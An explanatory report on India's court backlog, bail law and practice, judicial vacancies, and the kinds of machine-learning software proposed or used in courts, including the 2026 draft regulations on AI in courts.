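# Machine learning in India's courts: the case backlog, bail, and who decides

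## What should a newcomer know about Indian courts, bail and machine learning?

Machine learning is a way of building software from examples. Instead of writing out every rule for sorting court filings, a programmer gives the computer many filings that people have already sorted, and the program picks up statistical patterns that it can apply to new ones. Indian courts have adopted such software for translating judgments, transcribing hearings, legal research and clerical work in their registries. Researchers have also trained models to predict whether a judge will grant bail, which is the release of an accused person before the court decides the case. Both efforts have drawn attention because tens of millions of cases await a decision, and because Indian jails hold large numbers of undertrial prisoners, people held during investigation or trial, before any conviction. On 3 June 2026 the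 Supreme Court's AI Committee published draft rules for comment, the *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence in Courts, 2026* (the Draft Regulations).

### The three tiers and who runs them

India has a single hierarchy of courts for both national and state law. The district and subordinate courts, at the bottom, receive most new civil cases and hold nearly all criminal trials. Civil Judges and District Judges hear civil cases, such as disputes over land, contracts and family property, while Magistrates and Sessions Judges hear criminal cases, according to Data For India's *Judicial pendency in India*. Magistrates try most criminal cases. Sessions Courts try the most serious ones and hear appeals from Magistrates.

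The 25 High Courts sit above them. Most serve a single state, but some cover more, such as the Bombay High Court, which serves Maharashtra and Goa. High Courts hear appeals from the lower courts, but a person can also file a writ petition directly in a High Court, asking the judges to enforce a fundamental right or make a public authority obey the law. The Supreme Court, at the top, hears appeals from the High Courts, takes writ petitions, and settles disputes between states or between a state and the central government.

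The High Courts hold most of the authority to run India's courts, which is separate from the authority to hear appeals. Under article 227 of *The Constitution of India*, each High Court supervises every court and tribunal in its territory, apart from military ones. It can require reports from them, make general rules for their practice, and set the forms in which their officers keep records. *Article 235* adds control over the district courts and the courts below them, including the posting, promotion and leave of judges who rank below a district judge. A High Court also hires its own staff, and the state's treasury pays for its administration.

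The Supreme Court's rulings on law bind every other court, but the Constitution gives it no power to administer the High Courts. New technology therefore tends to arrive one High Court at a time. The Chief Justice of each High Court would likewise decide when the Draft Regulations take effect there, and could set different dates for different provisions.

### eCourts, the data grid and three measures

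eCourts is the government-funded programme that digitises the courts. The central government's Department of Justice leads it with the Supreme Court's e-Committee, and the High Courts carry it out with solutions fitted to their own regions, according to the Press Information Bureau's *E-Courts Mission Mode Project* (2024). A later overview from the Press Information Bureau, the government's press office, divides the programme into three phases. The phase from 2011 to 2015 put computers and basic networks into the courts. The next, up to 2023, brought electronic filing, more video hearings and the National Judicial Data Grid (NJDG). The current phase runs from 2023 to 2027.

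The National Judicial Data Grid (NJDG) is a public database of cases filed, pending and decided. Its figures come from the courts' own records, so they are only as current as each court's last update. For *Estimating Time to Clear Pendency of Cases in High Courts in India* (2023), Verma, Musaddi and colleagues collected the grid's High Court data over more than two and a half years. They found that the Bombay High Court updated its count of pending cases only once in that time, but that updates across the High Courts became much more regular from April 2019.

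People use several terms, often loosely, for what the grid measures. The standard definitions come from *Arrears and Backlog* (2014), a report by the Law Commission of India, the government's advisory body on law reform. The Supreme Court had asked the commission for a "rational and scientific" definition of delay. *Pendency* is the number of cases filed but not yet decided, however recently they were filed.

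*Delay* means that a case has been in the system longer than a case of its type normally should be. The Law Commission of India told the Supreme Court that no objective standard of normal time exists, and described two alternatives. Analysts can compare a court with the average or median court, which shows which courts are slower than others but not whether all of them are too slow. Or experts can study how long cases take, interview the people involved, and set a target for each type of case. Targets set by judges can only be guidelines, because a seven-judge bench of the Supreme Court held in 2002 that courts may not impose binding time limits on criminal trials.

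The *clearance rate* is the number of cases decided in a period as a percentage of the number filed in it. Over a year, pendency changes by the number of cases filed minus the number decided. If a court receives 1,000 cases and decides 900, its clearance rate is 90 per cent and its pendency grows by 100. At 100 per cent, pendency stays the same, however old the pending cases are. Some writers, including Data For India in a footnote, describe the ratio as cases filed divided by cases decided, so it is worth checking which definition a source uses.

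The Law Commission defined "arrears" as cases delayed without good reason and "backlog" as the excess of filings over decisions in a given period, but few people follow these definitions. DAKSH, a research group that studies Indian courts, found that a Supreme Court publication counted any case older than a year as arrears, while a 2009 conference of chief justices used the word for all pending cases. In ordinary speech, "backlog" also means all pending cases. Official figures often use the Indian units lakh (100,000) and crore (10 million).

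### How bail works

The rules are in the Ministry of Law and Justice's *The Bharatiya Nagarik Suraksha Sanhita, 2023* (2023), or BNSS, which replaced the Code of Criminal Procedure (CrPC) on 1 July 2024. The police may hold an arrested person for 24 hours. If they need longer, they must bring the person before a Magistrate, who decides whether detention continues.

Bail is conditional release from that custody in return for a written undertaking. A "bond" is the accused person's own promise to appear in court. A "bail bond" adds a surety, someone who vouches for the accused and may have to pay if the accused fails to appear. A person granted bail therefore stays in jail if they cannot provide the required bond or surety.

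Whether the accused has a right to bail depends first on the offence. A schedule in the BNSS marks offences as bailable or non-bailable. For a bailable offence, the police officer or court must release anyone who is ready to give bail, and must accept a personal bond from someone too poor to find a surety. Failure to give bail within a week of arrest is reason enough to presume that the person is too poor. Despite the name, people accused of non-bailable offences can get bail, but a judge has to decide whether they should.

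*Regular bail* is for a person already in custody. A Magistrate can grant it for a non-bailable offence, but must ordinarily refuse if there are reasonable grounds to believe the person is guilty of an offence punishable with death or life imprisonment, or if the person has certain serious earlier convictions. There are exceptions for children, women and people who are sick or infirm. The Sessions Court and the High Court have broader powers, so someone whom a Magistrate turns down can apply again to a higher court.

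*Anticipatory bail* is a court direction to release a person on bail if the police arrest them. Anyone with reason to expect arrest for a non-bailable offence may ask for it, except in cases of rape of a girl under 16 or gang rape of a girl under 18. Both the Sessions Court and the High Court can grant it, but in a September order the Supreme Court of India (2025) said applicants should go to the Sessions Court first. The judge may require the person to attend questioning, leave witnesses alone and stay in India.

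*Default bail* entitles the accused to release on furnishing bail, however strong the case, if the police have not filed their final report (usually called the charge sheet) within a fixed number of days. The limit is 90 days for offences punishable with death, life imprisonment or imprisonment for ten years or more, and 60 days for the rest. Older judgments and datasets use CrPC section numbers: 437 and 439 for regular bail (480 and 483 in the BNSS), 438 for anticipatory bail (now 482) and 167 for default bail (now 187).

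Under section 479 of the BNSS, a court must also release an undertrial prisoner who has spent half the maximum sentence for the alleged offence in custody, or one-third for a first-time offender. The jail superintendent must apply to the court when the prisoner reaches that point. The rule does not cover offences punishable by death or life imprisonment, or people with more than one offence or case pending against them. A judge may keep someone in custody past the halfway point by giving written reasons, but never beyond the maximum sentence.

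Outside these time rules, the judge has discretion. The three usual grounds for refusing bail, which come from court judgments, are that the accused may flee, may tamper with evidence or pressure witnesses, or may offend again. The BNSS addresses the same risks by requiring anyone released on a serious non-bailable charge to promise to attend court, leave evidence and witnesses alone, and commit no similar offence. All three grounds are predictions about what the accused will do. Judges also consider factors that are not predictions, chiefly the gravity of the charge and the apparent strength of the evidence.

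Indian courts are supposed to favour release before trial. Lawyers say that "bail is the rule and jail the exception", a maxim they trace to the Supreme Court's 1977 decision in *State of Rajasthan v. Balchand*. *The Bharatiya Nagarik Suraksha (Second) Sanhita, 2023*, a PRS Legislative Research briefing for legislators, explains that detention before conviction is meant to secure the accused for trial and protect the evidence, and is unnecessary when neither is at risk. Yet India's criminal procedure code requires a court to record its reasons when it grants bail for a non-bailable offence, and the drafters did not adopt a recommendation, listed by PRS Legislative Research, that courts briefly explain a refusal.

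Three special laws override the general code and make refusing bail the starting point. Under the Narcotic Drugs and Psychotropic Substances Act, 1985, when the prosecutor opposes bail in a case involving a commercial quantity of drugs, the judge may grant it only if there are reasonable grounds to believe both that the accused is not guilty and that the accused is unlikely to offend while on bail. The Prevention of Money Laundering Act, 2002 has the same double test, with exceptions for some groups, including women and the sick. Under the Unlawful Activities (Prevention) Act, 1967, the main anti-terrorism law, the judge reads the police papers and must refuse bail if there are reasonable grounds to believe that the accusation is true on its face. In practice, the accused has to start answering the case long before the trial.

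### Four kinds of software

Most of the confusion in the debate over AI and bail comes from mixing up four kinds of program. Suppose the police arrest a man for theft, and after 61 days in jail he has not been granted bail and the police have not filed a charge sheet. Each kind of program would produce a different output about him.

*Rule-based software* applies a fixed legal or arithmetic rule and does not learn from past cases. One example is the calculation of court fees, which Vikaspedia, a government information portal, lists among the eCourts services. For the man in jail, such a program would flag that he can claim default bail by counting the days since a Magistrate first ordered his detention and comparing the total with 60, a calculation a clerk could check with a calendar.

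*Outcome prediction* estimates what a judge will decide. A developer trains a model on old bail applications and the judges' orders on them, to find which features of an application go with which result. Given this man's application, the model might return a 70 per cent chance of bail. This figure doesn't estimate whether he would turn up for trial. The developer scores the model as correct whenever its prediction matches the judge's order, even if the order was unsound. The Draft Regulations would bar courts from using AI to predict the outcome of disputes.

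A *risk score* is a number or category that estimates how likely a person is to flee, reoffend or otherwise act in a given way. For example, a Magistrate might see a flight-risk rating at a bail hearing. To build a risk score, a developer needs records of what people did after release, such as whether they missed hearings or whether the police arrested them again. Old bail orders alone are not enough. The man in jail could get both a low risk score and a prediction that the court will refuse him bail, and both could be accurate, if judges in his district tend to refuse bail to people like him who would have come back. The Draft Regulations contain a separate ban on risk scores.

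*Generative language models* write text. Developers train them on large collections of documents to continue a passage plausibly, and the same ability lets them translate, summarise, answer questions and draft documents. For the man in jail, one could translate his application from Hindi into English or condense the police papers to a page. The text can be plausible but false, an error called hallucination. In *Gummadi Usha Rani v. Sure Mallikarjuna Rao*, a trial court relied on precedents that an AI tool had made up, according to Chambers, a publisher of legal guides. The usual safeguard is a "human in the loop", a person who must review the system's output and make the final decision. For a translated judgment, that person would compare the translation with the original.

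## How large is the backlog, and what causes it?

India's courts had about 56.5 million pending cases in late July 2026, nearly nine in ten of them in the district and subordinate courts. Law Minister Arjun Ram Meghwal put the total at 56.4 million (5.64 crore) in a written reply to the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of Parliament, according to The New Indian Express' *More than 96,000 cases pending in SC* (2026). His written reply to the Lok Sabha, the lower house, listed the pending cases in each tier of courts as of 28 July, according to Kashmir Life's *Jammu Kashmir High Court Pendency Rises to 44,551 Cases* (2026). The Ministry of Law and Justice (2025) had published the same breakdown for 28 July 2025, so we can measure growth over exactly one year.

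| Courts | 28 July 2025 | 28 July 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| District and subordinate | 46,669,624 | 49,916,653 | +3,247,029 |
| High Courts | 6,332,256 | 6,467,391 | +135,135 |
| Supreme Court | 86,844 | 92,755 | +5,911 |
| Total | 53,088,724 | 56,476,799 | +3,388,075 |

These totals are approximate. Thyagarajan's *26 cases pending in Supreme Court for 30+ years* reports figures from the Rajya Sabha reply that are about 90,000 lower for the High Courts and about 3,000 higher for the Supreme Court. Both replies used data from the NJDG, the courts' public database.

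In mid-November, *7,300 district judiciary posts vacant, 5.8 crore cases pending across India* (Mohanty, 2026) put the backlog higher, at more than 58 million cases, but gave the figure in its opening lines without attribution. This is probably the same three-tier count at a later date, though it exceeds what the earlier trend would predict. The backlog grew by about 9,300 cases a day in the year to July, and at that rate it would have reached roughly 57.5 million by 14 November. To pass 58 million, it had to grow by about 14,000 a day after July. Growth may have sped up, or the figure may have been rounded up, so the July figure is safer for comparisons.

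### Which cases are waiting, and where

Data For India calculates that the number of pending cases rose by 80 per cent in the decade to the end of 2025, to 54 million. The backlog grew fastest in the subordinate courts, from 26 million cases to 48 million. Most of this growth seems to be recent. PRS Legislative Research's *Pendency of cases in the judiciary* (2018) reported a rise of only 8.6 per cent between 2006 and April 2018, when the total was just over 30 million.

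Many of these cases are old. In the subordinate courts, nearly one in three has been pending for more than five years and one in ten for more than ten, according to Data For India. In the High Courts, almost half have been pending for more than five years and a quarter for more than ten. The Supreme Court is doing a little better, as 45 per cent of its cases are less than a year old and so may not be delayed. Thyagarajan reported that the High Courts had 80,634 cases more than 30 years old in July 2026. That is almost as many as the district courts had, though the district courts hold nearly eight times as many cases overall. Two-thirds of those 80,634 cases were in the Allahabad High Court, which serves Uttar Pradesh.

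About 77 per cent of the cases in the subordinate courts are criminal, including bail applications as well as trials. Most of these criminal cases start with the police. Criminal cases make up a smaller share of pending cases in the higher courts, at 30 per cent in the High Courts and 21 per cent in the Supreme Court. Data For India attributes the lower share partly to writ petitions, the largest category in the High Courts, where 18 civil writ petitions are pending for every criminal one.

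The backlog also varies widely between states. Over the decade, the number of cases pending in the subordinate courts tripled in Delhi and Haryana, to 1.6 million and 1.5 million. It doubled in Maharashtra, to 6 million, and in Uttar Pradesh, to 11.3 million, which is more than a fifth of the national total. Gujarat was the only state where the number fell. The age of pending cases varies too, with more than half over five years old in Bihar, compared with 6 per cent in Tripura.

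### Filings, disposals and a check on the data

The number of cases pending at the end of a year should equal the number pending at the start, plus cases filed, minus cases decided. Ministers' replies published by the Rajya Sabha (2026) include NJDG figures for every High Court that can be used to check this for a full year. The 25 High Courts began 2024 with 5,442,547 pending cases, received 2,425,532 new ones and decided 2,297,017, a clearance rate of 94.7 per cent. That should have left 5,571,062 cases pending at the end of the year, but the reported figure was 5,540,682, about 30,000 lower. Uneven updates by the courts could explain this gap of half a per cent.

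The backlog shrank in some courts and grew in others. The Chhattisgarh High Court decided 51,060 cases in 2024 and received 45,151, a clearance rate of 113 per cent, and its pending cases fell from 90,240 to 84,305. The Allahabad High Court had a clearance rate of 79 per cent, and its backlog grew by about 78,000 cases.

The identity also helps catch bad data. In the same replies, pendency at the Madras High Court jumps from 198,110 at the end of 2024 to 557,945 on 1 December 2025. Yet the court decided more cases in 2025 than it received, so its pendency should have fallen to about 182,000. The Bombay High Court's figures have the same problem. About 600,000 cases across the two courts therefore appear to come from a change in counting. Data For India notes that the Supreme Court's records give much lower totals for these two courts than the NJDG does, and that its own ten-year series switches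 from one source to the other. So some of the nearly 50 per cent growth it reports for the High Courts isn't real.

The number of pending cases in India grew by about 3.4 million in the year to July 2026. To stop that growth, each of the country's roughly 22,000 judges would have had to decide about 155 more cases over the year, or three a week. That average counts traffic fines and murder trials alike, so it is only a rough guide. Any remedy, including AI tools, has to raise the number of decisions or lower the number of filings.

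### How many judges are missing?

Press figures for judicial vacancies are inconsistent. Mohanty's article gives more than 7,300 empty posts in the district judiciary, but the line under its headline gives "more than 2,000" in the lower judiciary, which is the same set of courts. The Department of Justice counted 4,855 vacancies among 25,886 posts (19 per cent) on 1 December 2025, according to replies that the Rajya Sabha published. Kerala Kaumudi's *Lack of judges hits Indian courts, 5,155 posts vacant* (2026) gives nearly the same number, 4,848, a few months later.

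Maharashtra probably explains most of the conflict between the figures. In *A decade of judicial vacancies*, Naik found from the Supreme Court's annual reports that the state's sanctioned strength, the number of posts it has approved, rose from 2,442 to 5,471 in 2023–24. Naik suggests that the state was following a court management committee, which had recommended 30 judges per million people until better data became available. The Department of Justice still lists only 2,190 posts for Maharashtra. Adding the other 3,281, nearly all of them presumably empty, would bring the national total of vacancies to about 8,100, much closer to the 7,300 reported in the press. The figure of 2,000 is harder to explain, but it may cover only the lowest rank of civil judge, for which the department listed 2,324 vacancies.

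Naik reports that, by the Supreme Court's count, between 20 and 29 per cent of district posts were vacant throughout the decade to 2025. In November 2025, 297 of the High Courts' 1,122 judgeships were vacant, or 26 per cent.

Vacancies in the district courts and the High Courts have different causes. State governments and High Courts recruit district judges together. A proposal to appoint a High Court judge passes through the High Court's senior judges, the state and central governments, and the collegium, a group of senior Supreme Court judges. S. R. Singh, a retired judge of the Allahabad High Court, told Mohanty that this process starts only after a judge retires and then takes between one and nearly three years, although everyone knows the retirement date well in advance. The official procedure requires High Courts to send names six months before a post falls vacant, but the government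 concedes that they rarely do.

### Would more judges clear the queue?

Singh calls the backlog "a failure of appointments of judges", and other retired judges and senior lawyers agree. Some figures support them. Business Standard's *Datanomics* (2026) found that the number of judges rose from 20,573 in 2019 to 21,841 in 2025, while the number of judges per million pending cases fell from 555 to 403. But the ratio fell mainly because the number of pending cases grew, so it cannot explain that growth. The figures also suggest that filling vacancies would not be enough. With every approved post on the Department of Justice's list filled, India would have had about 27,000 judges in 2025, or roughly 500 per million pending cases, still below the 2019 level.

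Comparisons between courts suggest otherwise. Data For India cites a 2018 analysis by DAKSH, the court research group, which found only a weak correlation between the number of judges and the clearance rate. Recent figures fit that finding. The table below compares the Department of Justice's vacancy rates for December 2025 with the changes in pendency that Data For India reports for the same five places.

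| State or territory | District posts vacant, December 2025 | Pendency over the decade |
|---|---|---|
| Delhi | 6% | tripled |
| Maharashtra | 11% | doubled |
| Haryana | 17% | tripled |
| Uttar Pradesh | 29% | doubled |
| Gujarat | 31% | fell |

Gujarat, the only state of the five that reduced its pendency, also has the highest vacancy rate. Five places and one month of vacancy data are too few to show whether vacancies explain the differences between states, and Maharashtra's vacancy rate would be far higher if calculated from the larger count of posts. Still, if vacancies were the main reason some states do worse than others, we would expect Gujarat to be among the worst in the table.

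The theory that a shortage of judges causes the backlog fits the High Courts just as poorly. The Calcutta High Court had 28 of its 72 posts empty in November 2025, yet its pending cases had fallen by about 36,000 since the end of 2021. In 2025 up to 8 December, the Madras High Court decided about 406,000 cases with 55 judges, while the Allahabad High Court decided about 264,000 with 110. The two courts may hear different mixes of cases, but a gap that wide suggests that working methods also matter. The Supreme Court had no vacancies on 1 December 2025, yet it had about 8,000 more pending cases than a year earlier.

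Vacancies probably slow the courts down, since a courtroom without a judge can't decide cases, but they seem to explain little of the difference between courts. DAKSH's correlation compares courts with one another, so it doesn't show what would happen if a given court filled its empty posts. Extra judges can also make a difference without raising the clearance rate. A state that adds them because filings are rising may end up with the same rate as before. The government has told Parliament that High Court vacancies and pendency are "not necessarily directly related". That fits the data, though the government shares responsibility for filling those posts and has an obvious interest in saying so.

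New judges also need rooms and staff. India had 22,606 district court halls in October 2025, more than the 21,000 or so judges then at work but about 3,300 fewer than the number of approved posts. The shortage of stenographers and clerks is harder to measure. The states recruit them, and the central government keeps no national figures, according to the Rajya Sabha's *Vacancies in Lower Judiciary* (2025).

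### Adjournments and absent witnesses

Data For India found from the NJDG that most cases pending in the subordinate courts are waiting for witnesses to appear. A trial cannot move on until the witnesses have given evidence. If one fails to turn up, or a lawyer asks for more time, the judge adjourns the case, which has then taken a place on the day's list without getting closer to a decision. A 2017 study of the Delhi High Court by the Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy, cited by Data For India, lists lawyers' requests for adjournments, missing witnesses and absent judges among the causes of delay.

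This is why some people doubt that recruitment alone will help. Governance Now's *More judges will not fix courts without better court work practices* (2026) argues that India should fill its vacancies, but that delay will continue unless courts also change how they schedule hearings, control adjournments and assign responsibility for old cases. The government's list of causes includes weak procedures for tracking cases and for "bunching" them (hearing similar cases together). Neither source estimates the time lost, and nobody seems to have a national figure for adjournments. The argument is plausible and would help explain why courts with similar vacancy rates perform so differently, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence on vacancies.

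### Who fills the courts with cases?

Judges control only part of the problem. *'Judiciary Alone Blamed For Case Pendency'* (Bakshi, 2026) reports that Justice Dipankar Datta of the Supreme Court complained in August 2026 that the judiciary is often blamed for pendency when it is not solely responsible. Growth in filings has long been a major cause. PRS Legislative Research found that the subordinate courts raised their yearly disposals from 16 million to 19 million between 2006 and 2016, but pendency still grew because filings grew faster.

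Governments bring many of these cases. They were the appellants in 73 per cent of the cases that the Supreme Court admitted, according to research by Aparna Chandra, Sital Kalantry and William Hubbard that Data For India cites. Many of these appeals fail, including more than half of those in tax matters. Fewer government appeals would help the Supreme Court considerably but barely reduce the national backlog, because the Supreme Court holds less than 0.2 per cent of it.

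Traffic and other petty offences matter more to the subordinate courts. By the end of September 2025, India's 29 virtual courts, which handle traffic fines online, had received 89.6 million challans, or fine notices, and disposed of 78.4 million. The number received is larger than the number of cases now pending in the whole country. Petty cases also make clearance rates harder to interpret, since a court can reach 100 per cent by disposing of thousands of fines while its old murder trials and land disputes remain pending.

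The pandemic is the clearest single cause of the recent rise. According to Data For India, a large part of the growth in the subordinate courts' backlog came between the end of 2019 and the end of 2021, when COVID-19 kept courts from working normally. To clear the extra cases after reopening, courts needed a clearance rate above 100 per cent, which means resolving more cases than are filed. India's courts fell short of that rate in most years from 2018 to 2025.

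## How many bail pleas are pending or refused, and how are they decided?

India's jails held 511,542 prisoners on 31 December 2024, of whom 371,440 (72.6 per cent) were undertrials. These are the latest official figures from the National Crime Records Bureau, which a minister gave to Parliament in August 2026, according to Daily Excelsior's *India's prisons reach 112.7 pc occupancy in 2024*. The jails had room for 453,769 people.

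The undertrial share of prisoners rose from 66.2 per cent in 2005 to a peak of 77.1 per cent in 2021, The News Minute reports from the same statistics. *Prisoners of our conscience* (Rukmini S, 2026) traces the peak to the pandemic, when judges released convicts on parole to prevent outbreaks while undertrial prisoners waited for courts to resume hearings. The share fell once the courts were working normally.

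About 1.5 million undertrial prisoners left jail on bail during 2024, four times the 371,440 in jail at the end of the year. Dividing the second figure by the first gives an average stay of about three months, or less if we add people who left in other ways. Yet about two-thirds of those in jail on 31 December had already been there for more than three months. Nearly 30,000 (8 per cent) had been there for more than three years, up from 2.5 per cent in 1998. So many people get out fairly quickly, while a minority who stay for years take up much of the space.

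Nearly half of undertrial prisoners are under 30, and 63 per cent did not study beyond the tenth grade. In the states that report caste, two-thirds belong to the Scheduled Castes, Scheduled Tribes or Other Backward Classes, the official categories for historically disadvantaged communities.

Nobody knows how many of the 371,440 prisoners are in jail because a judge refused them bail. Some never applied, and others have a bail order but cannot meet its conditions. In November 2026, the Supreme Court told Uttar Pradesh to identify the prisoners in this last group, according to IANS's *SC asks UP to ensure release of under-trials granted bail* (2026). *Confused Purposes and Inconsistent Adjudication* (Surendranath and Andrew, 2024) notes that existing data cannot separate the three groups, although each would need a different remedy.

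### How many pleas are pending?

More than 262,000 bail applications were pending in India's district courts around 2025, according to 101Reporters' *Fear and loathing in lower courts*. They made up about half a per cent of all pending cases there, so deciding all of them would barely reduce the backlog, though it could matter a great deal to the applicants.

There is no published total of bail pleas pending in the High Courts. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ordered all 25 to send details of every pending bail application. Its later order recorded that all but four had responded by 23 March. Lawyers for two of the four said their courts had since responded, leaving Meghalaya and Tripura. At the next hearing, in May, the judges called the number pending in some courts "alarming" and singled out Allahabad and Patna as "the most problematic", according to The Pioneer's *Supreme Court directs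 High Courts to prioritise bail pleas amid rising pendency*. Press reports of that hearing give no numbers.

The Orissa High Court had 3,090 applications for regular bail and 3,516 for anticipatory bail pending at the end of July 2026, according to its *Pendency Report as on 31-07-2026* (2026). More than half of these pleas therefore came from people seeking protection from arrest rather than release from jail. If other courts have a similar mix, the number of pending pleas is a poor guide to how many prisoners are waiting for a bail decision.

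### What the court records leave out

In the largest attempt to study bail in the High Courts, researchers at the court research group DAKSH could not establish how often judges refuse it. They downloaded 927,896 bail cases from the eCourts portal, covering 15 High Courts from 2010 to 2021. *India is reeling under 'bail burden'*, their article in ThePrint, reports that the record did not name the law involved in 77 per cent of the cases, and that in 80 per cent it was unclear whether the judge had granted or rejected bail.

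The other 20 per cent are not a reliable sample of the whole, because courts that record outcomes may differ from courts that don't. Suppose judges granted bail in 60 per cent of the cases with a known outcome. The true rate for all 927,896 could be anywhere between 12 per cent, if judges refused every application with an unclear outcome, and 92 per cent, if they granted every one.

The missing legal provisions are almost as serious a problem. In a drugs case, unlike a theft case, the law may require the judge to refuse bail by default. Without knowing the offence, neither a researcher nor a model trained to predict bail decisions from these records could tell whether a refusal was due to the judge or the law.

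Mangla Verma, a human rights lawyer, told 101Reporters that district courts seem to grant and refuse bail in about equal numbers. Verma added that few people have analysed the data, so this is mostly an impression.

### Two studies of bail orders

Better estimates come from researchers who read the orders themselves. Surendranath and Andrew downloaded 94,342 bail matters from Delhi's Sessions Courts for 2017 to 2019. More than a quarter had no order online. The researchers removed those, along with anticipatory bail cases and applications that were neither granted nor refused, such as those withdrawn. From the remaining 38,666, they chose the most common offence at two levels of seriousness, which gave them 1,893 applications in theft cases and 1,243 in rape cases. They left out cases that also involved a special law, such as the one on sexual offences against children.

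Judges refused bail in 30 per cent of the theft applications and 46 per cent of the rape applications. People who are refused can apply again, so the share who never get bail should be lower than these rates. But a lawyer who expects to lose may withdraw the application, and the study does not count withdrawals. It also does not show how many applicants had already been refused by a Magistrate.

The table shows the main reasons judges gave for refusing. Many orders gave more than one.

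| Reason for refusal | Theft (563 orders) | Rape (561 orders) |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal antecedents | 57% | 2% |
| Seriousness of the offence | 52% | 80% |
| Evidence of guilt | 47% | 58% |
| Custody still necessary | 29% | 52% |
| May reoffend | 17% | not listed |
| May tamper with evidence | 10% | 26% |
| May abscond | 7% | 7% |

The three risks meant to justify detention before trial rank last. Surendranath and Andrew conclude that judges are using bail hearings to decide questions that belong at trial. They argue that apparent guilt should play no part in bail decisions, because a person who poses no risk should stay free until a court convicts them. They say a more serious charge should only raise the standard for showing that there is no risk.

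The judges could reply that they were following the Supreme Court, which treats the gravity of the charge and the apparent strength of the evidence as factors in their own right. The Court has also reasoned that someone facing a long sentence has more reason to flee, so a judge who writes "serious offence" may be thinking of the risk of flight. The orders are usually too brief to show whether this is the case, and they leave out much of what lawyers argue aloud.

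The evidence behind the stated reasons was often thin. Of the 322 theft refusals that relied on criminal antecedents, only 15 recorded an earlier conviction. The others used phrases such as "previous involvement in several cases". When judges granted bail, they nearly always required a bond and at least one surety. They chose from a few standard amounts between 10,000 and 25,000 rupees, and no order explained the choice.

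The second study is smaller and rougher. Chhabra (2026), in *Latent Bars To Justice*, an article on the legal news site LiveLaw, examined 500 bail orders, 100 from each of five districts in Rajasthan. The plan was to take consecutive orders from a cold month and a hot one to see whether the weather affected judges. Judges granted 58.6 per cent of the applications, so they refused 41.4 per cent, which is between the two Delhi figures. The rates are not strictly comparable because the Rajasthan sample covers many kinds of offence and includes anticipatory bail.

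Chhabra also compares groups of applicants. Those aged 18 to 25 got bail 65 per cent of the time, and those over 50 got it 29.4 per cent of the time. Women won 4 of 20 applications, though all 20 involved grave charges. People with criminal antecedents did slightly better than people without them (60 per cent against 56). The article reports no significance tests and gives the group size only for women. It names January and June as the sampling months in one place and adds February and July in another. The overall grant rate is useful, but the comparisons between groups are weak evidence of bias.

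### How much depends on the judge?

Both studies found that some judges granted bail far more often than others. In Delhi, at least four judges granted more than 95 per cent of the bail applications they decided in theft cases, while three refused more than 70 per cent. In Rajasthan, 5 of 27 judges granted bail more than 70 per cent of the time, and 3 granted it less than 30 per cent of the time.

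Some of this is luck. If the Rajasthan judges had shared the 500 orders equally, at 18 or 19 each, and had all been equally lenient, about four would still have gone above 70 per cent by chance. But we would expect fewer than one to fall below 30 per cent, so chance is less likely to explain the three who did. The judges surely did not share the orders equally, and a judge with only a handful could easily end up at either extreme.

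Judges may also have heard different kinds of cases. Surendranath and Andrew reduce this problem by comparing judges only on cases of the same offence, but those cases can still differ, since stealing a phone and stealing a car are both theft. They say that case records and courtroom observation would be needed to show how much the judge matters.

### Why trial judges refuse

Judges and lawyers most often cite fear as the reason for refusing bail. Surendra Mohan Sharma, a retired district and sessions judge from Rajasthan, told 101Reporters that trial judges worry someone will accuse them of taking money if they grant it. He said complaints lead to notices from the High Court, so judges "walk on the safe side" and refuse. Verma added that many judges assume a higher court can correct the decision.

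Ajay Kummar Pandey, a Supreme Court advocate, argues in Bar and Bench's *India's bail crisis* that nobody reviews a wrongful refusal, while a judge who grants bail can face scrutiny or a transfer. Pandey cites the case of Arvind Kejriwal, then Delhi's chief minister. A vacation judge granted him bail in June 2024, and the High Court stayed the order within a day. The procedure code adds to the imbalance by requiring written reasons only when bail is granted.

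The claim that fear leads judges to refuse bail rests on testimony from people who know the courts, and nobody seems to have measured the effect. A fearful judge would presumably refuse bail in rape cases above all, yet in the Delhi figures judges granted it in more than half of them. Fear may be stronger among Magistrates, or in cases that the press follows.

Delhi's prosecutors opposed bail in about 97 per cent of the applications in which the order recorded their position. The investigating officer's view seems to be a better guide to the outcome. In theft cases, judges granted bail 92 per cent of the time when the officer conceded a point in the accused's favour, and refused it 69 per cent of the time when the officer spoke against the accused. Officers may concede mainly when the case is weak, so these figures don't prove that judges defer to them. *'Double Standards'* (Jain, 2026) reports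 that in July the Supreme Court criticised Punjab and Maharashtra for opposing bail while failing to hold trials on time.

Judges also have very little time. Delhi's Sessions Courts decided 65 per cent of bail applications in theft cases and 56 per cent in rape cases on the day they first listed them. About 8 per cent of the orders gave no specific reason. Verma says that an overloaded judge finds it easier to postpone or deny bail. Haste can also favour the accused. On 19 January 2026 a Patna High Court judge disposed of 476 matters in one sitting, mostly bail pleas under Bihar's alcohol prohibition law, and granted bail in 463 of them. Several took less than thirty seconds, according to Live Law's *Record Disposal* (2026).

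Unclear standards probably explain more than any of these. The Supreme Court has said that bail is the rule, but in many later cases it has also said that judges should not grant it "as a matter of course". It has not settled who must prove that an accused person is a risk, or how strong the proof must be. Its benches still disagree. In 2026 two of its judges disapproved of an earlier decision to refuse the activist Umar Khalid bail and held that bail is the rule even under the anti-terrorism law, according to ThePrint's *Bail jurisprudence in India slow, not short on principle* (2026).

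Without firm guidance, many trial judges seem to keep people in custody until the police have finished investigating. In Delhi, judges wrote in 72 per cent of the orders granting bail for theft that custody was no longer required, which implies that it had been required before. Surendranath and Andrew also cite a 2020 study of three districts in Karnataka, which found that courts were more likely to grant bail later in a case, usually 15 days after arrest.

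### From trial courts to High Courts

A refusal of bail often leads to a new case. If the accused keeps applying up to the Supreme Court, a single arrest can add four bail cases to the courts' workload. DAKSH found that bail filings in the High Courts grew by about 35 per cent in eight years. In 2021–22, bail matters made up more than half of all cases in the Patna High Court and more than 60 per cent in Jharkhand's. Five of Patna's eight criminal benches were hearing bail matters.

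More arrests, as well as more refusals by trial judges, have added to the growth in bail pleas before the High Courts. Bihar's prohibition law made many people liable to arrest, and at the end of 2021 the state's jails held 17,642 undertrial prisoners on excise and prohibition charges. Nobody knows how much each cause contributes, because there are no reliable refusal rates for the lower courts.

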